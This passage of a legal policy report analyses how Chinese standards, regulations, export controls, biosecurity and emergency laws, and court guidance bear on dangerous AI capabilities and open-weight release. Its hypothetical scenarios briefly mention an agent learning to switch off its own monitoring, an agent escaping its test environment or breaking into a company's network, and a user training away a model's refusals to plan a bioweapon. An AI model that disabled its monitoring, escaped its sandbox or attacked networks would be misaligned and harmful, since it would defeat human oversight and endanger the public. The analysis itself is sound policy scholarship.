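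TC260 based GB/T 45654-2025 on the 2024 document but left the passage out. The new standard, including its appendices, doesn't mention AI that deceives people or copies itself, or the misuse of AI to make weapons. The reason is unclear. TC260 cut the whole chapter of general provisions, including a reminder to follow other laws, so the drafters may only have wanted to limit the standard to specific requirements. The omission doesn't show that they had stopped worrying about these dangers.

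The list of 31 risks also changed in status. In 2024 it was a normative appendix, so it was part of the requirements. In 2025 it became an appendix "for reference", as did the detailed test methods, including the refusal thresholds. The 90% pass rate stayed in the main text. Some of the new document's contents are therefore formally weaker, even though the document ranks higher than the old one.

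### Inspections and penalties

Article 19 of the measures lets regulators inspect a generative AI service, so they do not have to rely on the company's own tests. The provider must explain the sources, scale and types of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithms work. It must also give "necessary" technical and data support. Inspectors could plausibly ask for access to the model and run their own tests of its hacking or biology capabilities.

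An inspection might occasionally reveal something about an unreleased model. If a company had used a stronger in-house model to write training data for its chatbot, that model would be a source of the data, and inspectors could ask about it. They would have a much weaker case for demanding to test the in-house model, because the public does not use it.

Under Article 21, if a law or administrative regulation already penalises the breach, regulators apply that penalty. If none does, regulators can issue a warning or a notice of criticism and order the provider to correct the problem by a deadline. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service.

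The borrowed penalties can be heavy, including the Data Security Law's suspensions of business and the Cybersecurity Law's large fines for leaving banned content online. But regulators can use them only for conduct that also breaks the law that sets them. Neither law has an obvious penalty for launching a popular chatbot without a security assessment, so regulators would probably have to start with a warning and an order to do the assessment. The 2018 rules add little, because if a company refuses an assessment, the authorities announce on an official platform that its service carries security risks, and then supervise and inspect it.

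If the virus chatbot's instructions count as information that a higher law bans, its provider risks a large fine for failing to remove them. If they breach only the rule in Article 4 about other people's health, the provider may face no fine, although regulators could still suspend the chatbot.

The April 2023 draft was harsher. PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) notes that the final Article 21 dropped both fines and the power to terminate a service. The measures therefore create no fines, even though ministries can create small ones in their own rules. They do create a power to suspend services, although a penalty of that kind normally requires a law or an administrative regulation. The CAC could describe suspension as a way to get a problem fixed rather than as a punishment, and few companies would want to challenge their main regulator on the point.

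### From internal use to open weights

Suppose a company in Wuhan trains a model that turns out to be very good at taking over the control systems of water plants. For eight months only the company's 300 engineers use it, mainly to write software. The company then uploads the weights to Hugging Face under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. Within weeks, a cloud company in Beijing offers the model to the public as a chatbot, and a student in Xi'an runs a copy at home.

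| Step | Do the measures apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Wuhan company trains the model | No | It is developing AI without serving the public |
| Its engineers use the model | No | Internal use is outside Article 2 |
| It uploads the weights | Probably not | It supplies a model, not a service that generates content |
| The Beijing company launches the chatbot | Yes, to the Beijing company | It provides a service to the domestic public |
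| The student runs a copy at home | No | Nobody is providing a service to the public |

The third step is the only one open to serious dispute. Article 22 defines providers as those who offer services through programmable interfaces "and other means", and a regulator could argue that publishing weights is another means, since anyone with suitable hardware can then generate content. But the same article defines generative AI technology as models and related technologies, and Article 2 regulates the use of that technology to provide a service. On this wording, the Wuhan company has handed over the technology and left others to provide the service. If it also put up a web page where the public could try the model, it would become a provider.

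Once the Beijing company launches its chatbot, it has to comply with the measures and will probably need an assessment. The standard's question bank doesn't have to include questions about water plants, so the model could pass. If the company later discovered a customer attacking a water plant, it would have to act against the customer and report the attack, but it could do nothing about the student's copy of the model.

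The 2024 TC260 document might have slowed this down, because it required providers building on someone else's foundation model to choose one already filed with the authorities. That gave developers who published weights some reason to file their models if they wanted Chinese companies to build on them. The 2025 standard does not repeat the rule. The Wuhan company might still have to file its algorithm as a technical supporter under the deep synthesis rules, but it has no contract with the Beijing company and may not know about the chatbot.

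Chinese developers already publish the weights of very capable models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and uploaded its full weights eleven days later. The measures apply to the services Moonshot offers to the public in China, but probably not to the upload.

### The case for exempting research and open release

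Several of China's leading AI law scholars defend these exemptions. According to AI Safety in China, they and co-authors from Alibaba and DeepSeek argued in *Science* in October 2025 that Chinese regulation helps innovation by focusing on those who provide AI services and exempting scientific research and the open release of models. The first author is Zhu Yue of Tongji University, and the others include Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan, who led the drafting of two scholarly proposals for an AI law.

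According to Xinhua's *China's emerging AI regulation fosters open, safe AI future* (2025), a developer does not need to file a model that it releases on a platform such as GitHub or Hugging Face, or uses only for academic purposes. The article concludes that the Chinese system has been notably effective at encouraging open-source innovation while keeping safety risks under control.

The exemptions surely save researchers a lot of work. If every university group that adapted a small language model first had to build a bank of 2,000 questions, many would not bother. The evidence that the exemptions caused China's success with open models is weaker. Cheung and Wang report that Chinese open models overtook American ones in downloads in 2025, but they also describe other reasons for publishing weights. A product director at the Chinese developer Zhipu said in an interview that openness made the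 company famous and helped it win trust in the American market. ByteDance has the same exemption but keeps its Doubao models closed.

The *Science* paper accepts that dangerous misuse of open models could create "extreme risks" and suggests "a more cautious approach" to frontier models than to other open models. It also calls for developers to be more transparent about safety measures for frontier systems and to support their claims with evidence. People from Alibaba and DeepSeek endorsed this advice, even though both companies publish weights. The Interim Measures cannot put the advice into practice, because their exemption is as broad for a frontier model as for a student's small experiment. Cheung and Wang describe proposals for stricter treatment of the most capable open models, but none had reached legislation by August 2026.

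Some people in the industry think the danger is small. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that most people lack the computing power to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China's security. The engineer added that the United States, which has the computing power, already has stronger models of its own. The argument is reasonable for rival states and for attacks that need thousands of copies of a model running at once. It is much less convincing for biological weapons, because someone might need only a few days with a single copy on rented machines.

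## Biosecurity, research ethics, export control and emergency laws

China's laws on biosecurity, research, exports and emergencies deal with pathogens, weapons and disasters more directly than its laws on networks and data do. None of them requires developers to test a general-purpose model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. The Science and Technology Progress Law comes fairly close because it requires companies to review the ethics of their research, even if nobody outside the company uses the result. The Export Control Law also comes fairly close because it requires exporters to get a licence for technology they should know might help with weapons of mass destruction.

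These are the most useful provisions, set against the five questions:

| Provision | Whom does it bind? | What must they do? | What triggers the duty? | Who enforces it? | What sanction follows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity Law, Article 38 | Organisations doing high- or medium-risk biotechnology research | "Carry out risk assessments" and get approval or file | Research in a listed risk category | Health, science and agriculture authorities | Up to 2 million yuan and an order to stop |
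| Science and Technology Progress Law, Article 103 | Research institutes, universities and companies | "Carry out ethics reviews" | Research and development | Science authorities and other ministries | Orders to correct, confiscation and publicity, but no fine of its own |
| Export Control Law, Article 12 | Exporters | "Apply for a licence" | Export of technology that may help with weapons of mass destruction | Commerce Ministry | Probably 500,000 yuan or more |
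| Emergency Response Law, Article 35 | All organisations | "Regularly identify and assess" sources of danger | Nothing specific | Local governments | Up to 1 million yuan and suspension, but only after an emergency |

### Biotechnology research and biological weapons

The NPC Standing Committee adopted the Biosecurity Law in October 2020. It covers epidemics, laboratories, genetic resources and bioterrorism, and doesn't mention AI.

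Article 61 of the Biosecurity Law bans biological weapons and forbids anyone to "incite, fund or assist others in any way" to develop or acquire them. A developer that adapted a model for a customer it knew to be building such a weapon would clearly breach this ban. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model has a good defence, because inciting and funding are deliberate acts, so "assist" probably means deliberate help as well. The law sets no fine for breaching Article 61, which leaves punishment to the criminal law.

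Article 34 bans biotechnology research, development and application that endanger public health or otherwise harm biosecurity. Article 74 lets the authorities confiscate equipment and technical materials and fine the offender between 1 million and 10 million yuan. If the illegal gains reach 1 million yuan, the fine is ten to twenty times those gains, so a company that earned 5 million yuan could owe up to 100 million (about 14 million US dollars). The people responsible can lose the right to work in the field for life.

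Whether these provisions apply to an AI developer depends on what counts as biotechnology research. Article 85 defines it as using scientific and engineering principles to understand, modify, synthesise or use living things. A company that trains a model on viral genomes to design new viruses is plausibly doing that, even if it has no laboratory. Training a chatbot on general web text doesn't count, although the chatbot may learn a lot of virology. It is harder to classify a general-purpose model that a developer fine-tunes on virology papers and sells to vaccine makers.

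Article 38 matters more for prevention. Organisations doing high- or medium-risk biotechnology research must get approval or file the project, assess its risks, and write a control plan and an emergency plan. Under Article 36, the ministries decide which research falls into each risk class, so they could list the training of models that design pathogens without a new law. Developers would then have to assess the risk beforehand, even for models they never released. But the ministries would struggle to extend the list to general-purpose models, because Article 36 only lets them classify biotechnology research.

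The law may also burden careful developers more than careless ones. The most convincing test of whether a model helps with biology is to have volunteers follow its instructions in a real laboratory, using harmless organisms. A company that runs such a trial is doing biotechnology research and must follow the safety rules for it, but those rules don't apply to a company that never checks.

In practice, the law protects the public mostly by controlling materials. Article 39 bars individuals from buying or holding listed equipment and biological agents, and organisations that buy them must register the purchase. These controls still work when someone has excellent instructions from a model, if they need something on the list.

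### Ethics review of AI research

The Standing Committee revised the Science and Technology Progress Law in 2021. Article 103 now requires research institutes, universities and companies to set up ethics review procedures "in accordance with relevant state provisions" and to review their scientific and technological activities. Unlike Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law, it imposes a duty on companies. It also applies to research itself, so a company can't avoid it by keeping a model in-house, as it can with the 2023 Interim Measures.

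The science ministry and nine other bodies issued general rules for science and technology ethics reviews in 2023. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) published a draft of AI-specific rules in August 2025 and adopted the final measures with nine other departments on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)*. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* traces the system back to policy opinions from 2022 and describes its core as self-review by the institutions that do the research.

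A company's own ethics committee or an outside service centre carries out the review. According to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026), the review should focus on human well-being, fairness and justice, and whether the technology is controllable and trustworthy. It also covers details such as how the company selected its training data. According to GMT8 Press's translation, the committee also considers whether the project's risks are reasonable.

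A good committee could use the word "controllable" to ask whether an agent might escape its test environment, and refuse to approve the project until engineers had improved the isolation. But a committee that discussed only bias in hiring software would also have held a review. The official summary doesn't mention weapons or hacking. CSET's introduction to its translation of the draft, MIIT's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, describes the aim as confirming that the technology neither endangers human lives nor undermines the Party-led social order. Content control is therefore part of this system too.

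Some projects also need a review by outside experts. The 2026 measures list three kinds, which match the AI items in the 2023 rules:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- models, apps and systems that can mobilise the public or guide social awareness
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings that involve safety or health risks

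An agent that runs a chemical plant clearly belongs to the last group. A hacking agent may belong there too, because the Chinese text uses the broad word *anquan*. A popular chatbot probably belongs to the second group, for the same reason it needs an assessment under the Interim Measures. But a model that is very good at designing pathogens and only advises a company's own scientists doesn't fit easily anywhere on the list, because it makes no decisions by itself and doesn't influence the public.

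For a listed project, the company's committee or service centre first does its own review. The company then applies to the local authorities for the expert review, or to the relevant ministry if it is a central state-owned enterprise. An expert group replies within 30 days, and the committee or service centre makes the final decision based on the group's opinion. It then generally has to re-examine the project at least every six months. If the ethical risks change greatly, the whole process starts again.

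That last rule is valuable because, unlike the CAC's 2018 assessment rules, it plausibly covers a jump in capability. If engineers found halfway through training that a factory-control agent had learned to switch off its own monitoring, the company would struggle to argue that the risks were unchanged. However, the measures rely on the company to notice the change and report it.

The ten departments issued the measures as a notice, MIIT Lianke No. 75 of 2026, rather than as a signed ministerial order, which suggests that they rank below a departmental rule. This hardly affects the duty to hold a review, because Article 103 itself imposes that duty and the notice only fills in the details, but it means that the notice can't create penalties.

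Any sanction therefore has to come from the law. Article 107 bans research that endangers national security or human health or violates scientific ethics. Under Article 112, the authorities can order the offender to correct the breach, confiscate illegal gains and take back public research money. In serious cases they can publicise the violation and bar the offender from publicly funded projects. The article also allows administrative penalties "according to law", but sets no amounts, so a fine would need a basis elsewhere. A university would probably fear these sanctions. A rich private company that has never taken a research grant has less to lose, although it would still want to avoid the publicity.

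The system is also very new. In May 2026 MIIT launched a pilot programme in provinces that host national AI pilot zones, to work out how the reviews should run. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) gives algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence as examples of the risks that prompted it, which are real problems but very different from the risks posed by pathogens.

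### The AI export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the Commerce Ministry and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of technologies that are banned from export or need an export licence. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 concern solar power and 5 concern biomedicine. In Announcement No. 48, the Commerce Ministry (商务部, 2026) invited comments until 15 November.

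These measures are based on the Foreign Trade Law and the State Council's regulation on importing and exporting technology, not on the Export Control Law, although English-language news reports call them export controls. The 2026 licensing catalogue for dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, does cite the Export Control Law. Either basis is firm enough to support a new duty on companies. Article 20 of the Foreign Trade Law requires the Commerce Ministry to draw up the technology catalogue with other departments, an express delegation of a kind not found in Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law.

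The announcement also requires exporters to register before they export any of the 40 technologies. This duty took effect immediately and lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. Exporters must state the recipient, country, purpose and approximate price. The announcement doesn't require safety tests or set a penalty for failing to register.

The draft divides AI technologies into those it would ban from export and those it would restrict:

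| Ban on export | Licence needed |
|---|---|
| AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities |
| Models trained on core data and then used to provide services | Models trained on important data and then used to provide services |
| High-performance agents made mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Other agents above a certain level of performance |

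The entries on agents and training data come from the draft's annex, reproduced in 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), and from a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account run by the state broadcaster. The controls would also cover AI chip design and the fast connections inside large computing clusters. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) also lists the top-ranked foundation models as targets.

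The entries on malicious code and vulnerabilities address capability risk directly, since they cover technologies according to the harm they can do. The entries on training data depend instead on what a model learned from, so they would bar the export of a small model trained on core data, whatever its capabilities, but would not cover a model that learned to design pathogens from published papers. They would also make the Data Security Law's grades matter much more to AI developers than they do now, and give companies another reason not to declare their data as important.

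The draft is lenient on open weights. Companies that open-source AI technology would get automatic licences or similar treatment. According to Xinhua, this would amount to approval as soon as they apply. The controls would not cover technology already in the public domain through open release or academic papers. Yuyuan Tantian reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading Chinese developers, had registered and gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing within a week of the announcement. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* describes the controls in a heading as "not the end of open weight".

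On 24 October, Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model in the three-trillion-parameter class, and said it planned to publish the weights. It had also reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The announcement may have encouraged this, since it came only eight days earlier and singled out hacking technologies, but it did not require developers to weaken a model before publishing it.

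The rules for other kinds of business abroad are stricter in places. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers would need a licence. Letting the same customer use the model through an app or a programmable interface would not, because the technology itself stays in China. As a way to protect trade secrets this makes good sense. It does little about misuse, because a foreign user who wants help with an attack can get it through the interface just as well. (The provider can at least monitor that user and close the account.)

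### Safety or strategic advantage

The Commerce Ministry gives safety as its first reason for the AI entries. Its spokesperson said that malicious code technology could harm national security and all of humanity if non-state actors or hostile groups obtained it, and that the controls should keep AI under human control. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, supports this account by linking Beijing's early discussions of export controls to its growing concern about the hacking capabilities of Chinese models. FDD also notes that the United States briefly imposed controls on Anthropic's latest products in June for the same reason.

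Other reports emphasise competition. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, summarising a July press report, describes an attempt to slow the acquisition of advanced Chinese technology. The ministry was then talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign downloads of model weights. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the October proposals as part of China's geopolitical competition with Washington.

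The draft's entries suggest both motives. Industrial policy alone does not easily explain a ban on exporting tools that write malicious code, while controls on solar cell production are hard to explain as a way of keeping AI under human control. 央视新闻 reports that the ministry also promises to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, which is how a country protects a commercial lead. A safety regulator would remove a technology once it was no longer dangerous, and an old model that can help with a weapon stays dangerous after better ones appear.

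The treatment of open weights is the strongest evidence that safety was not the main concern for general-purpose models. Under the draft, a developer would need a proper licence to install a restricted model in one foreign factory, but could publish the same model's weights worldwide almost automatically. If the ministry were mainly worried about what people might do with these models, it would have controlled open release more strictly than a single installation.

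### Weapons and the Export Control Law

The Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, works mostly through lists of controlled items. However, Article 12 also requires a licence for unlisted goods, technology and services if the exporter "knows or should know" that they may be used to design, develop, produce or use weapons of mass destruction, or for terrorism. The requirement also applies if the authorities notify the exporter of such a risk.

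The Cybersecurity Law's reporting duty gives AI developers an incentive not to test their models. The words "should know" weaken that incentive. If other companies had publicly reported that similarly capable models could help people make pathogens, officials could argue that a developer should have checked its own model before sending it abroad.

A developer could argue that almost any useful technology "may" help with a weapon, including search engines and chemistry textbooks, and that Article 12 can't require a licence for all of them. This is a fair objection to applying the clause to ordinary models, but a weak one for a model that gives much better help than a textbook. The developer could also deny that publishing weights is an export. Article 2 covers both transfers out of China and the supply of controlled items to foreign organisations and individuals. Uploading weights to a foreign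 website seems to fit, although the drafters probably had shipments and contracts in mind.

The Export Control Law's penalties suit free models better than the penalties for breaching the technology catalogue. For exports without a licence, Article 34 sets fines of five to ten times the value of the business, or 500,000 to 3 million yuan if that value is small or zero. The State Council's technology trade regulation, which backs the catalogue, sets fines of one to five times the illegal gains, which is hard to apply to a company that gives its weights away. However, Article 34 punishes unlicensed exports of "controlled items", and a developer could argue that an unlisted model isn't one. The ministry could settle this by notifying the developer of the risk, or by using Article 9 to place models of a certain kind under temporary control for up to two years.

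Article 12 covers only exports, so it doesn't apply to a model that stays inside China, even if the company gives it to every university in the country.

### Emergencies

The Emergency Response Law covers natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and attacks on public security, whatever their cause, so if someone used a model to start an epidemic, the law would apply to the epidemic. The Standing Committee passed the first version in 2007 and revised it in June 2024, expanding it from 70 articles to 106. The revision mentions AI only as a tool the state should use more in emergency response. The national emergency plan, which the leadership updated in early 2025, names AI among the risks to prepare for, but it is a policy document and mainly instructs officials.

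Article 35 requires all organisations to assess sources of danger regularly, remove hazards promptly and report possible emergencies under the applicable rules. Read literally, this would oblige a developer to find out whether its unreleased model was dangerous, but "source of danger" (危险源) is an industrial safety term for things such as a tank of chlorine. Because AI developers, unlike factories, have no detailed rules on how to identify such sources, an official who accused one of breaching Article 35 would struggle to show what it should have done.

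Under Article 96, the authorities can suspend a company's business and fine it 50,000 to 200,000 yuan, or up to 1 million yuan in especially serious cases. They can impose these penalties for poor prevention only after it has led to an emergency of at least the second-lowest of the four levels.

Once an accident or epidemic has begun, Article 73 of the emergency law lets governments restrict the use of equipment and halt business activities that could make the harm spread. They could use this power to take a chatbot offline or shut down a data centre, but not to recall weights that thousands of people had already downloaded. It is also doubtful whether they could stop a company from training a model that had not yet caused an emergency. AI Safety in China reports that Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wants the State Council to have explicit authority to suspend the development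 or deployment of extremely dangerous AI, which suggests that the emergency law does not already clearly provide it.

The Standing Committee amended the Emergency Response Law again on 6 November 2026, in a decision that changed fifteen laws. Xinhua's report names the law but describes no new duty under it. The amendment very probably changed nothing for AI, because decisions that amend many laws together usually make small adjustments, such as updating the names of ministries, and a duty on AI developers would have been major news. Anyone relying on the 2024 article numbers and fines should still check them against the amended text.

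### An open model that helps with a biological weapon

Suppose a company in Nanjing trains a general-purpose model and publishes the weights on an American website. It has tested the model's abilities in coding and mathematics but never in biology. Five months later, a former laboratory technician in Changsha downloads the weights and spends a weekend training the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Over the next six weeks, the technician uses the model to plan how to grow a deadly bacterium and release it in a railway station. Its advice corrects two mistakes that would have ruined the work. A suspicious equipment supplier calls the police, who find a live culture in the technician's flat.

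The technician is clearly liable. Article 61 of the Biosecurity Law bans making the weapon. Under Article 125 of the Criminal Law, illegally making or storing pathogens in a way that endangers public security brings three to ten years in prison, and in serious cases the penalty ranges from ten years in prison to death. If the motive was terrorism, preparing the attack is a separate crime. None of these offences depends on where the technician got the instructions, so the model's help is not a defence, and prosecutors don't need to prove it.

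It is much harder to find a duty that the company breached before it published the weights. Nobody attacked a network or stole data, and the Interim Measures probably don't cover the upload. The Biosecurity Law's duty to assess risk doesn't apply either, because training a general-purpose model isn't biotechnology research.

The company had to hold an ethics review. If it skipped the review, it broke Article 103 of the Science and Technology Progress Law, and the authorities could order it to correct the violation and, if it was serious, publicise it. But if its committee approved the project after a two-hour meeting about bias and privacy, the company could reasonably argue that it had complied, even though nobody asked about pathogens. An expert review was compulsory only if the model fell into one of the three listed groups, and experts examining its influence on public opinion might not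 have asked about pathogens either.

If the model was on the October list, the company also had to register before publishing it. The Commerce Ministry would have learned from the registration that a powerful model was about to leave the country, but not that the model could help grow a bacterium.

That leaves Article 12 of the Export Control Law, which is the best argument against the company. The company arguably exported the weights by uploading them to an American website, and officials could say it should have known that a frontier model might help with biological weapons. They would not need to show that anyone abroad had misused the model, since the breach would be exporting without a licence. But the licence requirement would have protected the people in that railway station only incidentally. If the company had published the same weights on a Chinese site that only Chinese users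 could reach, the technician could have done the same thing and Article 12 would not have applied.

The company's position would be far worse if it had tested the model before release, found that it gave practical help with dangerous bacteria, and published it anyway. It could no longer deny that it knew of the risk under Article 12. Prosecutors might also consider whether it had assisted the technician in breach of Article 61. A prosecution on that basis would probably fail, because Chinese criminal law requires people who commit a crime together to share an intention. The company had never heard of the technician, and knowing that somebody might misuse a model isn't enough to show a shared intention.

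The Interim Measures' duty to act against misuse could have helped only if the technician had used the company's own chatbot.

If the attack had succeeded, the victims could also have sued the company under the Civil Code's general rule that people who cause harm through their own fault must pay for it. They would have to show that the company was careless and that this caused their injuries. The company would point out that the technician had deliberately removed the safeguards and then committed a serious crime. The victims could answer that the danger was well known. In an academic essay described by AI Safety in China, Xiao Xi of Jilin University had already warned that models with their safety training removed make it easier to obtain and reconstruct dangerous biological materials.

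## What regulators and courts have enforced against AI companies

China's best-publicised AI penalties are for failing to label AI-generated content. Regulators took several such actions between November 2025 and spring 2026, and none punished a developer for what its model could do. People can also sue when AI harms them, and in September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued guidance on those lawsuits. The guidance mostly concerns faces, voices, reputations and copyright, but its general rule on fault could support a claim over a dangerous capability once it has harmed someone.

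### The labelling rules

The CAC, the industry ministry, the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator published the labelling rules on 14 March 2025, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025). The rules took effect that September, together with GB 45438-2025, a mandatory national standard on how to make the labels.

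China's labeling rules require both visible and hidden labels, as Inside Privacy explains in *China releases new labeling requirements for AI-generated content* (2025). If someone generates a picture of a flooded subway station, viewers should see a notice that AI made it, and the file's metadata should record the same fact. Under the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the visible label must remain when the user downloads the file.

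The CAC issued the labelling measures under a notice, which suggests that, like the 2026 measures on ethics review, they rank below a departmental rule. But they have firmer support than most documents of that rank, because they implement labelling requirements already in departmental rules, including the 2023 Interim Measures, and the accompanying standard is mandatory. Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law requires network products and services to meet mandatory national standards, so a service that ignores the labelling standard arguably breaks a statute.

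Labels are also easy to check, because an inspector can open an app, generate a picture and download it. Finding out whether the same company's model can help with a cyberattack would take specialists and an agreed test.

Labels help against hoaxes and fraud but do nothing about capability risk, because labelling a recipe for a nerve agent doesn't make it less dangerous.

### Penalties since November 2025

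The CAC began penalising apps less than three months after the rules took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals*. In February 2026 it published a batch of cases about platforms that carried unlabelled AI content, summarised in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases regarding investigations into online platforms*. TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026) gives the totals for that campaign. OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives a later, larger figure, which may include some of the February accounts.

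The action that matters most for AI developers came on 28 April 2026, against three ByteDance products. The Cyberspace Administration of China found that the video editor Jianying (CapCut), the virtual-character app Maoxiang (Catbox) and the AI generation platform Jimeng (Dreamina) had not labelled AI content effectively (Jiang, 2026, *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*). Reuters reports that the regulator cited the Cybersecurity Law and related rules.

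| Date | Target | Conduct | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Mobile apps | Missing AI labels | Warnings, orders to correct and removal from app stores |
| February 2026 | 13,421 accounts, and the platforms that carried them | Unlabelled AI content, including invented stories and impersonation of public figures | Penalties on the accounts, removal of over 543,000 items, and orders to platforms to inspect more |
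| April 2026 | Jianying, Maoxiang and Jimeng | Ineffective labelling | Summons, orders to correct, warnings, and penalties for the people responsible |
| Reported in May 2026 | More than 98,000 social media accounts | Unlabelled AI videos and other content | Removal of the accounts |

The amended Cybersecurity Law had been in force for almost four months when regulators acted against ByteDance, so they very probably applied the new text. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) presents the action as part of an effort to curb misinformation. The case leaves open whether regulators would use the law's security duties against a dangerous model.

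According to Reuters, the CAC gave no details of the penalties on individuals, so it is unclear whether anyone paid a fine. Removal from app stores, which the CAC had used in November, would surely have hurt ByteDance far more than a warning.

All four actions concerned labelling. The February campaign also involved content control, because it covered invented stories and impersonation. None of the four concerned personal data, network security or capability risk.

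Those zeros apply only to these four actions, which cover about half a year. They do not show that regulators have ignored the other groups since 2023 or have never punished a company for launching a service without the required security assessment. Local cyberspace offices and other agencies also announce their own penalties. In February 2026, for example, the market regulator published five cases of unfair competition involving AI, according to Merits & Tree's AI bulletin for that month.

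### Early lawsuits

One of the first lawsuits over a chatbot's false answers arose from a June 2025 exchange in which a user asked an AI app about university admissions and the app described a campus that did not exist. When the user objected, the app repeated the claim and offered 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. It acknowledged the error only after the user supplied the university's admissions information, and then suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. 浙江法治报 (2026) reports that the user sued there for 9,999 yuan.

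The court dismissed the claim in January 2026. It held that an AI system is not a legal person and can't make a promise for itself or for the company that runs it. The company had also argued that it had taken enough care and that the user had lost nothing. Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, sees the case as part of a move by Chinese courts towards fault-based liability.

A court held an AI provider liable after its model made up a criminal accusation, according to *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), an article in the Supreme People's Court's newspaper, 人民法院报. In April 2024, the Beijing Internet Court ruled that using AI to recreate someone's identifiable voice without consent can infringe that person's rights, according to *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes*.

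In September 2025 the Beijing Internet Court published eight model cases on AI (*涉人工智能典型案例*, 2025). The first is a copyright dispute over a picture that the plaintiff had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. National Law Review cautions that such cases are not binding precedents and may have limited authority unless the Supreme People's Court has also selected them.

### The Supreme People's Court's opinions

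The Supreme People's Court's *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见*, issued on 7 September 2026, has 24 articles on how judges should apply existing laws to AI disputes. As Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, it is a judicial policy document, not a law or a formal judicial interpretation. It creates no new law, so a ministry could not use it as the legal basis for a testing rule.

These are some of the harms it covers:

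| Harm | Who may be liable | When |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned faces and voices | Whoever makes or uses the clone | The person did not consent |
| Chatbot answers that damage someone's reputation or privacy | The provider | It fails to act promptly after proper notice |
| The same, when a user provoked the answer on purpose | The user, and the provider after notice | The answer causes harm |
| Generated content that infringes copyright | Developers, providers and users | Depends on their control, care and profit, among other things |
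| Accidents in cars with driver assistance | The driver, manufacturer and seller | A defect and the driver's fault together cause the harm |

Article 3 requires fault by default, so most victims have to show that the defendant was careless or acted on purpose. Judges should consider how autonomous and transparent the system is, what risks it poses, what the developer did to prevent harm and what was technically possible. Zhao writes that the court wanted to avoid discouraging innovation while the technology is young.

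A provider generally doesn't have to act on a defamatory answer until the victim complains, but it can't ignore obvious wrongdoing. According to 人民法院报, the court's adjudication committee did not rule out using Article 1197 of the Civil Code against AI companies. Under that article, a provider shares liability with a user if it did nothing when it knew or should have known that the user was violating someone's rights through its service.

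Victims have an easier case when the AI is in a physical product. Sun Haoliang (2026), in *规则转译*, explains that goods such as self-driving cars fall under product liability, while generative AI mainly produces information and does not directly injure anyone. Product liability depends on a defect, so if a factory robot crushes a worker's hand because its model failed to respond to a stop command, the worker does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Someone injured by a bomb would have to prove carelessness to win a case against the company whose chatbot had helped the bomber.

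### Civil claims over dangerous capabilities

The court does not mention cyberattacks or weapons in its summary of the 24 articles, although in its announcement it quotes Xi Jinping on the need for timely measures against loss of control. Article 3 is still broad enough to cover these dangers.

Civil law also has an advantage over the laws that regulators enforce. Although a regulator can fine a company only for breaking an enacted rule, a judge can find a company careless even if it broke none. If leading developers routinely tested whether their models would help with pathogens and one company did not, a judge could treat the omission as fault even though no Chinese law required the tests.

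The freight company in Chengdu, whose network the Hangzhou developer's agent broke into, would have a fairly strong claim because the developer ran the agent itself and no outside criminal was involved. The judge would look at how well the developer had isolated and monitored the test, which is the kind of precaution relevant under Article 3. The freight company lost 3 million yuan, three times the realistic maximum fine, so the developer might have to pay more in the lawsuit than to the regulator.

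Victims of a biological attack planned with an open-weight model would have a much harder case. They would need evidence of what the developer knew and which tests it skipped, and most of that evidence would be in the developer's own files. In copyright cases, a developer that denies infringement must produce evidence about its training data and how its model works, according to 中国青年报's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026). The Supreme People's Court set out that rule only for copyright, so victims of an attack could not count on it.

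The developer would also point to Article 2, under which judges should consider the differences between open and closed models, including how far the risks spread and how much control each party has. A company that has published a model's weights can't control what people do with them, which suggests lighter liability. The victims could answer that the company was careless to give up control without first finding out what the model could do. The victims' argument seems stronger for a frontier model, but the opinions don't settle the point.

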